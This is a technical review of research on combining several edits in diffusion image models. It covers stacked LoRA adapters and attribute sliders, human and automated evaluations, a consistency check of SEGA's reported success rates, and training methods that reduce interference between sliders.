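Merging failed most clearly when Foteinopoulou and colleagues loaded every available adapter, including those that the prompt didn't call for. The images were incoherent, and CLIPScore fell from an average of 33.4 with only the required adapters to about 27 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 35.3 to 28.6 on FLUX. ComposLoRA has eleven adapters in each style, so merging evidently fails somewhere between five adapters and the full collection. But that collection includes conflicting characters, styles and backgrounds, so merging more than five compatible adapters might still work.

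*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that only 1.6% of requests in one commercial image service's logs used more than one adapter. Four adapters were used in 43 requests, five in ten and six in six. Speed is unlikely to be the reason so few requests combined adapters, since requests took 39 seconds on average with one adapter and 45 with three. The logs don't include any measure of image quality.

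None of these studies establishes a maximum number of adapters. ComposLoRA has only five categories, each cast in the SDO tests has at most five characters, and the SliderSpace team chose to activate three sliders. For merged characters, the evidence suggests losses from the second or third adapter onwards, with large differences between casts and models. For attribute sliders, the fifty-slider images show that a large stack can produce a coherent picture, but not that it makes fifty separate edits.

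## Human ratings of several edits made at once

To find out which edits in a stack worked, researchers can show people the image and ask about one attribute at a time. *SEGA* used this method to evaluate semantic guidance with stacks of four edits, and published enough detail for readers to check the conclusions.

### Four edits to one face

The team generated 250 portraits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, each from different starting noise, and edited ten facial attributes one at a time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then answered questions such as "Is the person wearing glasses?" with yes, no or cannot tell. Three people answered each question, and the team accepted an answer if at least two gave it. Each batch of 28 questions included three about real photographs, as a check on the worker.

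The team had first tried to label the images with a classifier. It was more than 95% accurate on real celebrity photographs, but its accuracy on the generated faces was below 20% for some attributes.

Each test used only portraits that initially lacked the attribute. The success rate where raters agreed was 95.0% across 1,922 single additions and 92.1% across 420 removals.

The team then tested two combinations of four edits made at once. The first added glasses, a smile, curls and a beard to 55 portraits, and all four edits succeeded in 90.7% of them. The second, applied to 45 portraits, removed a smile, added makeup and a hat, and made the person female. All four edits succeeded in 75.6% of those portraits. The table compares each edit's success rate alone and in combination.

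| Edit | Alone | With three other edits |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses (first combination) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Smile (first) | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| Curls (first) | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| Beard (first) | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| No smile (second) | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| Makeup (second) | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Hat (second) | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Gender, to female in the stack (second) | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The SEGA paper concludes that the directions do not interfere, because most rates hardly change. It adds that the joint success rate would be zero if two of the four edits excluded each other. But mutual exclusion is the most extreme kind of interference, and if one edit only sometimes weakened another, the joint rate would fall without reaching zero.

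The team also argues that a stack's success depends only on the joint probability of its edits. If the edits succeeded independently, each at the rate it reaches alone, all four would appear in 93.4% of images for the first combination and 92.5% for the second. The first result is close to this prediction, but the second is 17 percentage points below it.

### The rates do not fit together

The joint rates are also too low to be consistent with the individual rates measured in the same stacks. An image fails the joint test if any of its four edits fails, so the share of failing images cannot exceed the sum of the individual failure rates, even if every failure falls on a different image. In the first combination, the smile fails in 3.6% of images and the curls in 1.8%, so at least 94.6% of images should show all four edits. In the second, the failure rates add up to 16.0%, so the joint rate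 should be at least 84.0%.

A second check gives the exact joint rate, the share of images with all four edits, instead of a minimum. The four individual rates add up to the average number of successful edits per image, and so do the shares of images with at least one, at least two, at least three and all four edits, which the paper also reports. In the first combination, the individual rates add up to 3.946 and the first three shares to 2.982, which leaves 0.964 for the joint rate. The same calculation gives 0.840 for the second combination.

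| | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|
| Starting portraits | 55 | 45 |
| At least three edits succeeded, reported | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| All four succeeded, reported | 90.7% | 75.6% |
| Lowest joint rate the individual rates allow | 94.6% | 84.0% |
| Joint rate implied by all the other figures | 96.4% | 84.0% |

The rates therefore can't all describe the same set of images. A likely reason is that raters disagreed about some of them. For single edits, the paper calculates success only on images where at least two raters agreed. For the stacks, neither the table's caption nor the appendix explains how an image is counted when raters agree on three edits but not on the fourth.

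Suppose the team left such an image out of the disputed edit's own rate but counted it as a failure in the joint rate. In the second combination, 97.6% for makeup fits 41 successes out of 42, and 88.6% for the hat fits 39 out of 44. Three of the 45 portraits would then have disputed makeup and one a disputed hat. With the seven clear failures, that makes 11 unsuccessful portraits and 34 successful ones, which matches the reported joint rate of 75.6%. For the first combination, the same rule gives 92.7% instead of the reported 90.7%, a difference of about one portrait.

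This explanation doesn't account for everything. The paper reports 100% agreement on every edit in the second combination, but 97.6% and 88.6% can't be shares of 45 images, and neither can 81.8%, its figure for overall agreement on that combination. The results for single edits contain a similar error, giving 98.9% agreement for removing glasses from only six portraits. Only the raters' original answers could show which figures are wrong.

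Disagreement among raters also can't explain the whole shortfall in the second combination. Without the four disputed portraits, the joint rate would be 34 out of 41, or 83%, still almost ten points below the rate predicted from the single-edit rates.

### What the same portraits would show

Most of the remaining gap comes from the hat. The reported rates imply that when the hat was the only edit, it failed on two of 210 portraits and raters disagreed about two more. Those 210 should include all 45 portraits in the second combination, since none of the 45 originally had a hat. When the edits were combined, the hat failed on five of the 45. Even if those five included all four problem cases, at least one portrait had a hat when it was the only edit and lost it when the others were added. The number is more probably four or five, because a random 45 of the 210 would be expected to include only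 about one of the four problem cases.

This is evidence of interference if the hat edit had the same strength in both tests and 88.6% does mean 39 out of 44. It involves only a few portraits, and the published totals don't show which ones.

A matched control would compare each edit alone and in the stack on the same portrait. It would show how many edits were lost in the stack and how many worked only there. Overall success rates can hide these changes. For example, if two smiles disappeared in the stack and two others appeared only with another edit's help, the success rate for smiles would stay the same. The SEGA team probably needs no new ratings for this comparison, because workers have already judged the single edits on these portraits.

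Finding the cause would require new images. For the hat, the team could leave out one of the other three edits at a time and see which omission brings the hat back. Raters could also check attributes that nobody meant to change, since the published results cover only the attributes each edit targeted. A combination of edits could score 100% on those even if it also made every person look ten years older.

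Yes-or-no questions also don't capture partial effects, since a broad grin that shrinks to a faint smile still counts as a smile. The workers did not rate image quality, which the team measured with FID (lower is better). Editing improved the score from 117.73 to 59.86. The paper attributes this to guidance removing distortions already in the faces, but it gives no separate score for images with four edits.

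### Semantic guidance against three other methods

In a separate study, *SEGA* compared semantic guidance with Composable Diffusion, Prompt-to-Prompt and the text-embedding method of Wu and colleagues. The researchers tuned each method on one set of starting noises and tested it on another, without selecting the best results. Raters again judged whether the requested attributes were present.

| Method | Several edits | Small changes | Style transfer | Removing objects |
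|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic guidance | 80% | 91% | 90% | 30% |
| Composable Diffusion | 35% | 72% | 100% | 35% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 35% | 68% | 65% | 5% |
| Text embeddings | 35% | 65% | 65% | 0% |

Semantic guidance leads the other methods by the most when several edits are made at once. The paper doesn't give the sample size, but all four success rates for this task are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 images per method. If so, semantic guidance succeeded on 16 images and each other method on 7. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 58% to 92% for semantic guidance and 18% to 57% for each other method, so the lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

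The comparison with Composable Diffusion is the most informative, because semantic guidance differs from it only in the threshold, warm-up and momentum. The result suggests that at least one of these additions helps when edits are combined, but it doesn't show which one. Prompt-to-Prompt scored low partly because it accepts only one editing prompt, so edits can't be entered separately.

Raters also compared pairs of images in which both semantic guidance and Composable Diffusion had made the edit. They judged the semantic guidance image closer to the original in 83% of pairs and the Composable Diffusion image closer in 13%. This comparison leaves out any images that semantic guidance kept close to the original by failing to make the edit.

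### Concept algebra on unusual styles

Wang and colleagues tested concept algebra, which replaces one concept's part of the score, on combinations that rarely occur in training data. They paired seven styles, including Gothic stained glass and Victorian botanical illustration, with seven subjects, including a nuclear power plant and a jazz concert. For each of the 49 pairs, ten raters saw a reference image for the style, another for the subject, and the results of three methods in random order. The raters ranked the results by how well each matched both references, and could also reject all three.

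| Raters' first choice | Share | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept algebra | 47.6% | 2.3 points |
| Composable Diffusion (adding scores) | 16.4% | 1.7 points |
| Ordinary prompt | 16.2% | 1.7 points |
| All bad | 19.8% | 1.8 points |

Raters preferred concept algebra's images nearly three times as often as those from either alternative. But they rejected all three images about a fifth of the time, so an edit can rank first without working well.

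The standard errors match those calculated by treating all 490 judgments as independent. They are probably too small, because ten people judging the same images tend to agree. If all ten always agreed, the study would effectively have only 49 independent judgments, and the standard error for concept algebra would be about 7 points. Even then, concept algebra's 31-point lead over score addition would be about three times the standard error of the difference.

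Wang and colleagues started the style edit late, as in their mathematician example. The late start may explain part of the preference, since it helps preserve the content with any method. For score addition they used Liu and colleagues' software, and they don't mention delaying the style edit there too. A fairer comparison would start the style edit at the same step in both methods.

The study tests how well one style edit works with existing content, not how well two or more edits work together. Style and content are nearly causally separable, so the result is weak evidence about attributes that affect the same features, such as a smile and a beard.

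### Human studies since 2025

Human raters have judged combinations of character, clothing and style adapters, as in ComposLoRA. In recent studies of attribute sliders, however, raters mostly judge one slider at a time, even when the method is designed for several.

*CompSlider* (Zhu, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) trained a single network with 16 sliders to reduce interference between them. Its human study tested two of the sliders separately, one for a flat graphic style and one for the number of objects in a scene. About seven experts in image generation preferred CompSlider in 54.7% of comparisons and ordinary concept sliders in 34.2%, and called the rest ties. The two methods used different image models, which may have influenced their preferences. The paper's only evidence for moving several sliders at once is example pictures.

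Chiu and colleagues had 59 people rate sliders for smiling, age and weight, each applied on its own. On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary concept sliders scored 3.01 for preserving the rest of the image on Stable Diffusion XL and 3.98 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The base model can therefore greatly affect ratings even for one slider, so a rating study of several sliders at once would need to cover more than one model.

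The newest studies also asked people to rate only single sliders. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues collected 881 comparisons from 25 people, who dragged one slider back and forth to compare two methods. In *SliderEdit++*, annotators chose the smoothest and most faithful sweep of one slider, while AI models scored the test with several sliders. According to the paper, its interference scores are not fully reliable because these models often miss small changes.

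One of these single-slider studies, *ScoreDial* (2026), has a design that would also suit stacks. In it, 15 people scored how slippery a tyre looked, or how translucent a piece of soap was, without knowing the requested value. Eight of the 48 images each person saw were repeats, which showed how consistent their scores were. The average scores followed the requested values closely, with rank correlations of 0.83 for tyres and 0.86 for soap. To test a stack, researchers could ask raters to score only the smile while varying the age slider without telling them. If the smile scores rose or fell with the age setting, the age slider would be affecting the smile, and the size of the trend would show how much. This method would also detect a smile that only became weaker, which a yes-or-no question would miss.

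*LatentGandr* (2026) studied people using several sliders together, though with an older type of image generator than a diffusion model. Participants adjusted the sliders to reproduce a target image. Several found a slider harder to understand when it changed more than one feature at once, and some suggested adding labels.

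## Automated measurements of pairs and triples of sliders

Software can measure every attribute in every image, including those that nobody meant to change. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen and colleagues took such measurements of images made with combined sliders. They trained five sliders for Stable Diffusion XL, covering brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint, then tested every pair and triple, turning each slider both up and down.

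### Five attributes with formulas

A simple formula computes each attribute from the pixels. Let $R$, $G$ and $B$ be a pixel's red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$ be its luma, an estimate of how bright the pixel looks.

| Attribute | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Brightness | mean luma, combined with the share of pixels whose luma is above 0.2 |
| Saturation | mean of (largest channel − smallest channel) / largest channel |
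| Warmth | mean of $R - B$ |
| Contrast | standard deviation of luma |
| Tint | mean of $(R+B)/2 - G$, which separates magenta from green |

Measured attributes such as warmth and saturation are not fully independent. A slider that warms a grey pixel from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) raises its warmth by 0.2, but also raises its saturation from 0 to 0.33. No slider could make a grey scene both warmer and less saturated, so some combinations conflict regardless of the model.

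Each slider is a LoRA adapter of rank 4. Chen and colleagues train all five in one run but switch on only one per update, at a random strength and with a random sign. If $\Delta M$ lists the resulting changes in the five measurements, the main part of the loss is

$$\left\|\,\mathrm{diag}(\nu)^{-1}\,[\Delta M - \pi u\,m_k e_k]\,\right\|^2.$$

Here $k$ is the active slider, $\pi$ is its sign, $u$ is its strength, and $m_k$ is the change requested at strength 1. The vector $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\nu$ puts the five measurements on similar scales. The loss therefore trains the slider to change one measurement by a particular amount and leave the other four unchanged. A text-trained slider has no such target for the attributes it should leave unchanged.

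Decoding a full image at every update would be slow, so training uses a rough colour preview computed directly from the latent. Before training a slider, the team divides the attribute's natural variation by the preview's error and keeps attributes with a ratio above 1. The five attributes had ratios between 2.8 and 9.1. Sharpness had a ratio of 0.42, and when the team trained a sharpness slider anyway, it tended to change sharpness in the wrong direction.

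### A common unit of change

To compare brightness with tint, Chen and colleagues divide each change by the attribute's natural range, the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles in a reference set of ordinary images. They define three quantities for a single slider:

- Effect is how far the slider moves its own attribute over a full sweep, in natural ranges.
- Drift is the largest movement among the other attributes, in their own natural ranges.
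- Selectivity is average effect divided by average drift. At a selectivity of 2, the slider moves its own attribute twice as far as the one it disturbs most.

For stacks, they also report additivity error but give no formula. The name suggests that it measures the difference between the change a stack produces and the sum of the changes its sliders produce individually.

Calibration then makes the sliders' settings comparable. For each slider, the team raises the strength step by step on four calibration scenes and finds where the average change first reaches 0.6 of the natural range. That strength becomes setting 1. On new scenes, this reduced the spread between the strongest and weakest sliders from 63-fold to 2.2-fold. The calibration uses only positive strengths, so negative settings rely on each slider working about equally well in both directions.

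The comparison with other methods covers single sliders only. It includes AttributeControl, which moves text embeddings along learned directions.

| Selectivity | Brightness | Saturation | Warmth | Contrast | Tint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.47 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| AttributeControl | 2.18 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.17 |
| Text Slider | 1.81 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
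| FreeSliders | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 0.86 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| Measured Sliders | 4.62 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 2.59 |

Measured Sliders has the highest average, but its training used the same measurements as the test. FreeSliders, the training-free method of Ezra and colleagues, did better on saturation and tint. Chen and colleagues never stacked the rival sliders, so their results don't show whether a stack of measured sliders works better than a stack of ordinary ones.

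### All ten pairs and all ten triples

The team tested the pairs and triples of sliders on six scenes that it had not used for calibration, with two random seeds per scene. Each pair has four combinations of signs and each triple has eight, which gave 480 images of pairs and 960 of triples in total. No two sliders had been active at the same time during training.

| | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
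| Every requested attribute moved the right way | 96.7% | 86.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 93.8–99.4% | 80.3–92.0% |
| Smallest requested effect, in natural ranges | 0.356 | 0.240 |
| Additivity error | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Drift in attributes whose sliders were off | 0.349 | 0.406 |
| DINO similarity | 0.878 | 0.822 |
| Passed the strict criterion | 45.2% | 15.1% |

The drop from 96.7% for pairs to 86.1% for triples is larger than the extra attribute alone can explain. Since 3.3% of pair images failed, each requested attribute went the wrong way in at most 3.3% of them on average. At that rate, no more than 10% of triple images could fail, even if every failure fell on a different image. But 13.9% failed, so individual attributes became less reliable when a third slider was on. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only six scenes.

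The fall in the smallest effect is harder to interpret, because the weakest of three sliders will usually be weaker than the weakest of two even if the sliders don't affect one another. For drift, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. A pair leaves three attributes unadjusted and a triple leaves only two, so if drift is again the largest unwanted movement, it should be slightly lower for triples, but it rose.

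Additivity error grew by a factor of 1.8 from pairs to triples. Three sliders form three pairs, and if each pair contributed an error of similar size and random sign, the typical total would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. Interactions between pairs could therefore account for most of the increase, although this depends on how the team calculated the error. If pair interactions do explain most of it, measuring pairs could help predict which larger stacks will fail.

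### How the pass mark changes the limit

The direction test accepts any movement the right way, however small, and ignores the rest of the image. The strict criterion adds four conditions:

- Every requested effect is at least 0.2 natural ranges.
- Every requested attribute lands within 0.25 of its target.
- Drift in the other attributes is at most 0.5.
- DINO similarity is at least 0.8.

A user who wants four in five images to succeed could combine three sliders under the direction test, but not even two under the strict test.

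The strict pass rate also depends heavily on the thresholds. For triples, the average smallest effect is 0.240 against a minimum of 0.2, and average DINO similarity is 0.822 against a minimum of 0.8. Many images must lie close to these limits, so many more could pass under a slightly looser criterion. The similarity condition also penalises some successful edits, because large changes in brightness and tint make an image less similar to the original.

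Chen and colleagues don't report how often each condition failed or how many single sliders would pass, so stacking may not have caused some failures. The saturation slider has a selectivity of 0.97, which means it disturbs another attribute about as much as it changes saturation. Suppose one slider always failed the criterion and the other four always passed, alone or together. Then 60% of pairs and 40% of triples would pass, because larger sets are more likely to include the bad slider. A falling pass rate can therefore result from one poor slider or from interference between good ones.

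The tests also combine at most three sliders. Running every set of four and the full set of five, with all signs, scenes and seeds, would take 1,344 images, fewer than the 1,440 already generated. The results come from one image model. The team also trained four of the measured sliders on FLUX, but reports no results for combining them there.

### Age and expression are different

Photo-editing software can change brightness or tint without altering what a picture shows, but making a person look older means changing their skin and often their hair, and one expression can rule out another. *PixelSmile* (2026) describes an editor for facial expressions and a test that blends six basic expressions in pairs. Nine of the 15 pairs gave plausible mixed expressions. Fear and surprise collapsed into a single expression, while anger and happiness gave unstable results.

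Semantic attributes, such as old age and grey hair, are also often correlated in the training images. Brightness and tint are probably less correlated with other attributes, since almost any scene can be bright or dark.

Some semantic pairs might still combine better than brightness and contrast, which both depend on every pixel. A hat and a smile, for example, occupy different parts of a portrait. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* reports that "female" and "Asian" behaved together much as they did alone, although it changed prompts instead of adding directions.

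No formula measures age or a smile, so Zhu and colleagues use a face classifier, whose mistakes affect the result. *SliderEdit++* uses scores for how well an image matches a caption. Its test moves one slider and keeps the others fixed. For each of the other attributes, it scores every image in the sweep and averages how far the scores lie from their mean. A low value should mean little interference, but a slider that does nothing also gets a perfect score. The scoring models also often miss small changes, which can make the sliders look more independent than they are. The method's overall score for several sliders is 0.88, compared with 0.71 for its predecessor, but this figure also includes the smoothness and consistency of the edits.

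*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* compares rival methods on three semantic attributes (old age, a smile and makeup), alone and in pairs, on Stable Diffusion XL. A vision-language model scored each edit for success, preserved identity and natural appearance, and a face-recognition network measured identity separately. The table averages the published results over the three attributes and the three pairs.

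| Method | Edit score, one attribute | Edit score, two | Face similarity, one attribute | Face similarity, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 4.16 | 4.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| AttributeControl | 4.23 | 3.99 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| All-in-One Slider | 4.20 | 4.31 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

AttributeControl has the highest edit score for one attribute and the lowest for two, so a ranking of single sliders doesn't necessarily hold for combinations. The edit score doesn't show whether both attributes appeared, because it averages success with identity and appearance. With Concept Sliders, faces edited to look both old and smiling stayed closer to the original (0.50) than faces edited to look only old (0.43), which suggests that the slider strengths may have differed between tests.

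### Two sliders from weak to strong

All of these tests use one setting per slider or average over several. *FouRA* (Borse, Kadambi and colleagues, 2024) varies the strengths of two sliders separately. FouRA is a version of LoRA that works on the frequencies of a layer's input instead of the input itself. With each method, the team trained an age slider and a curly-hair slider for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and combined the two in grids of images, with strengths between −8 and 8.

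In the grids, a strong age slider interfered with the hair when the hair slider was weak, and the interference grew with the age slider's strength. When both were strong, ordinary LoRA sliders visibly distorted the face. FouRA produced fewer artifacts and remained stable up to a strength of 8 for many prompts. Part of the conflict may arise because the training prompt for old age includes the words "gray hair", so the age slider learned to change the hair as well.

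Borse and colleagues also observed changes in gender and race, especially at strengths of 4 or more, even though training covered 20 combinations of gender, race and other attributes to prevent them. Their examples include an age slider that changes the person's gender when used alone, so excessive strength can cause this problem without a second slider. They report this from example images and don't count how often the changes occur.

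The grids add the sliders' noise predictions instead of their weights, which avoids the extra terms that appear when weight changes pass through several layers together. Those terms therefore can't be the cause of the distorted faces. Two strong edits can still be incompatible when their predictions are added.

Borse and colleagues ran a related test with two style adapters, one for paintings and one for blue fire. They raised both strengths together and scored the images with HPSv2, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. The table compares the pair with each adapter alone.

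| Strength of each adapter | Both together | Paintings alone | Blue fire alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| 0.8 | 31.2 | 27.7 | 33.8 |
| 1.0 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 32.7 |

The columns use different prompts, so only the declines are comparable. Between strengths of 0.6 and 1.0, the pair's score fell by 2.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the paintings adapter alone and 1.3 for the blue-fire adapter alone. On this measure, greater strength lowers quality, but combining the adapters doesn't clearly make the decline steeper.

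### Number of sliders against total strength

Adding a slider at its usual strength changes both the number of directions and the size of the total edit. This is true of Chen and colleagues' triples, so their results can't show how much of the extra failure comes from the third direction itself rather than from the larger edit. If every slider keeps its setting, going from two to three raises the sum of the settings by 50%, and it raises the length of the total edit by 22% if the directions are perpendicular and equally long.

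An experiment has to hold the total fixed to separate the two, but the result depends on how the total is defined. Suppose each pair of sliders produces an unwanted change proportional to the product of their strengths, as the extra terms from merged weights roughly do, and that these changes add up. With $k$ sliders, each at strength $r$, the unwanted change is proportional to $r^2k(k-1)/2$. The table shows this change relative to its value for two sliders, which is set to 1.

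| Sliders | Each strength fixed | Length of a perpendicular sum fixed | Sum of strengths fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 1.6 |

Under these assumptions, most of the growth disappears when the sum of the strengths stays fixed, but much of it remains when only the length stays fixed. A study could therefore find that the number of sliders has a large or small effect, depending on how it defines total strength. Chen and colleagues could test both definitions by repeating the triples at 67% and 82% of their usual settings and comparing them with the existing pairs.

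*SliderEdit* (2025), which describes the predecessor of SliderEdit++, comes closest to varying both. The experiments applied one, two or three written instructions to photographs of faces, with seven strengths for each instruction, producing 7, 49 or 343 images per prompt. The table gives the average distance from the original photograph, combining LPIPS, DINO and face identity.

| Instructions | FLUX-Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
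|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.363 |

The second instruction adds more distance than the third on both models. This could mean that later edits change the image less, that they overlap with earlier ones, or that the distance measures level off. The distance also includes the changes the user asked for, so it can't distinguish a successful second edit from damage to the face.

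The SliderEdit grid would allow the right comparison, between one instruction at full strength and two at half strength. But the published averages cover the whole grid, so the total strength rises with the number of instructions here too. The paper also reports the best match to the requested attributes, which on FLUX-Kontext rises from 0.263 with one instruction to 0.297 with three. This is weak evidence that the edits help one another, because the best of 343 images with three instructions will usually score higher than the best of seven with one.

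Tsoumplekas and colleagues weighted the adapters' predictions so that the weights add up to 1. Under plain averaging, however, the character adapter's weight falls from a half in a stack of two to a fifth in a stack of five, so a less recognisable face in the larger stack doesn't by itself show that the other adapters did harm. A control would combine the character adapter at a weight of one fifth with the unmodified model at four fifths. If the face were just as hard to recognise as in the stack of five, the cause would be the lower weight rather than the other four adapters.

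## Training and sampling changes that reduce interference

If correlated attributes cause interference, training a slider to ignore the correlation should reduce the interference. Several teams have designed methods to remove this cause or another one, such as a loss that ignores side effects. Testing whether removing a cause helps with combined controls requires comparing two versions of a method that differ only in that respect, while moving several controls at once. Almost none of the published comparisons meet both requirements.

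| Suspected cause | Change meant to remove it | How the team tested the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated attributes | Concept Sliders: preserved concepts | One edit |
| Too much freedom to change the weights | Concept Sliders: low-rank limit | One edit |
| No penalty for side effects | Measured Sliders: zero targets for other attributes | One slider at a time |
| Oversized edits | Measured Sliders: realistic targets | One slider at a time |
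| Training only on common combinations | CompSlider: random combinations | One slider at a time |
| Text embeddings that mix attributes | All-in-One Slider: sparse directions | One edit; only the full method ran on pairs |
| Training on single instructions | SliderEdit: suppressing one instruction among several | Two edits at once, example images only |
| Controls with overlapping effects | SliderEdit++: perpendicular effects | Several edits at once, full method only |

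### Correlated attributes and low rank

Gandikota and colleagues tested whether correlated attributes explain why an age slider changes a person's race or gender. They trained the slider with and without preserved concepts, which are attributes named in both prompts of a pair. They also trained a version without LoRA's low-rank constraint. They edited 2,500 images with each version.

| Age slider | Race or gender changed | CLIP score change | LPIPS |
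|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10% | 3.93 | 0.06 |
| No preserved concepts | 36% | 3.39 | 0.17 |
| No low-rank limit | 19% | 3.18 | 0.23 |

Using preserved concepts reduced the unwanted changes by nearly three quarters. The edit also became stronger, so the reduction did not come from a weaker edit. Correlation therefore seems to explain much of the interference with race and gender. The remaining 10% could come from correlations that the prompts missed or from another cause. Gandikota and colleagues suggest choosing the preserved concepts automatically.

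The low-rank limit also helped, since without it the slider changed more of the picture while producing less of the requested edit. Gandikota and colleagues think the limit makes training find the smallest set of changes that produces the attribute. A full update can change backgrounds and clothing as well. The test compares one low-rank version with an unlimited one, so it doesn't show which rank works best.

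When sliders are stacked, each one would have to preserve every attribute that the others control. An age slider that preserves only race can still turn hair grey and disturb a hair-colour slider. In a set of fifty, each slider would need at least 49 preserved concepts, and so at least 98 predictions per training step for the prompt pairs alone. Gandikota and colleagues didn't train sliders this way, and their test edited only age.

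### Side effects and oversized edits

A list of preserved concepts protects attributes indirectly, through the wording of prompts. Chen and colleagues instead measure the attributes that should stay fixed during training and penalise any change in them. This penalty reduced drift in the most disturbed attribute by 53.4% on Stable Diffusion XL and 58.8% on FLUX.

Selectivity, the ratio of the intended effect to that drift, rose from 1.83 to 4.34 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 1.68 to 3.86 on FLUX. Combined with the reduction in drift, these ratios imply that the intended effect grew by about 11% on Stable Diffusion XL and shrank by about 5% on FLUX, so weaker edits can't explain the improvement. More than half of the drift was avoidable and occurred because nothing in the loss discouraged it.

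The penalty covers only the attributes that the team measures. A contrast slider could leave brightness, saturation, warmth and tint unchanged and still make a face look older by deepening the shadows around the eyes. Preserved concepts have the same weakness, but they can cover almost anything a user can name in a prompt, while a zero target needs a formula that works during training.

Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the requested change. Oversized targets caused the sharp fall in DINO similarity mentioned earlier, and targets within the natural range reversed it. An adapter that must make a scene brighter than any ordinary picture of it probably has to change the scene itself. Some apparent interference between stacked sliders may therefore come from individual sliders that learned to make excessive changes.

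Joint training can also leave one slider too weak. If brightness naturally varies ten times as widely as tint, a brightness error of the same relative size adds a hundred times as much to an unscaled squared loss, so training does little to reduce tint errors. Dividing each error by the attribute's natural variation increased the weaker slider's response by a factor of 22 to 169 across four pairs of measurements. Without this correction, a user might wrongly blame another slider when a tint edit doesn't appear.

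A fourth component, called a semantic anchor, pulls each edit towards the difference between two opposing text prompts. The table shows averages for brightness, contrast and saturation.

| | Effect | Drift | Selectivity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the anchor | 1.493 | 0.664 | 2.839 | 0.875 |
| Without it | 1.701 | 0.780 | 2.497 | 0.783 |

The anchor reduced drift by 15% but also reduced the intended effect by 12%. Part of the gain in similarity may therefore come from smaller edits, which a user could also get by turning the sliders down.

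These comparisons measure one slider at a time. Chen and colleagues ran only the complete method on pairs and triples, so the high success rate for pairs doesn't show which component helped. Regenerating the 480 pair images with sliders trained without zero targets would show whether zero targets also reduce drift when sliders are stacked.

### Training on random combinations

CompSlider addresses a different suspected cause of interference. Separately trained sliders are never combined during training, and even a network that learns all its attributes together is trained mostly on common combinations, so it can learn the correlations between attributes.

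Zhu and colleagues built CompSlider for an image model that accepts a text prompt and an image embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers that describes a picture. The embedding normally comes from a source image, but CompSlider, a smaller diffusion model, generates it from the prompt and 16 slider values. The sliders cover age, a beard, four expressions, five hair colours, two head rotations, tone, graphic style and scene complexity. The image model stays frozen.

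For training, attribute classifiers score about 3 million images, and the scores become the slider values. Training then adds up three losses:

- The diffusion loss makes CompSlider reproduce the embedding of the real image from its text and its 16 scores.
- The disentanglement loss uses a second, random set of slider values. A small classifier receives the embeddings generated from the real and the random values and has to work out how much each of the 16 values differs, to within one of 20 ranges.
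- The structure loss keeps the two embeddings close when the slider values differ by no more than 0.1.

No real image exists for a random combination of slider values, so the diffusion loss can't use such combinations. The disentanglement loss needs only the known slider values, so there is no need to collect pictures of the same person at different ages or with different expressions.

The random combinations can include implausible ones, such as high values for two hair colours that a person wouldn't have together. If each of the five hair-colour values were drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, at least two would exceed 0.5 in 81% of combinations. The loss still requires the classifier to recover every value, even in implausible combinations.

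The classifier can also recover the values when the attributes aren't independent. Suppose one number in the embedding is the smile value plus half the age value, and another is the age value alone. Raising age then also raises the smile, but the classifier can recover the smile exactly by subtracting half the second number from the first. The disentanglement loss could therefore be close to zero while the sliders still interfere. Testing whether the method works in practice requires checking the generated images.

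Zhu and colleagues tested sliders for age, smiling, anger, surprise and sadness with 300 prompts and five settings per slider. They moved one slider at a time and counted how often a separate face classifier found a change in the other attributes. They also measured how often the person remained recognisable and how far each slider moved its own attribute.

| Method | Other attributes changed | Same person | Range of the slider |
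|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 27.22% | 83.17% | 54.43% |
| Prompt Sliders | 24.31% | 80.23% | 46.25% |
| CompSlider, diffusion loss only | 36.68% | 63.21% | 42.06% |
| CompSlider, with disentanglement loss | 19.87% | 49.29% | 63.27% |
| CompSlider, all three losses | 14.04% | 90.95% | 59.02% |

The three CompSlider versions provide the best evidence because they differ only in their losses. With the diffusion loss alone, the 16 jointly trained sliders still interfered more than the separately trained Concept Sliders, so joint training is not enough by itself. Adding random combinations nearly halved the interference and widened each slider's range, so interference didn't fall just because the sliders had weaker effects.

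But the person also became harder to recognise. Changing the person's identity can make the classifier's task easier, because it makes the embeddings for different slider values more distinct. The structure loss fixed most of this problem and further reduced interference, but slightly narrowed the range. Extending the loss to differences of up to 0.5 preserved the person in 96.44% of comparisons but reduced the range to 25.50%.

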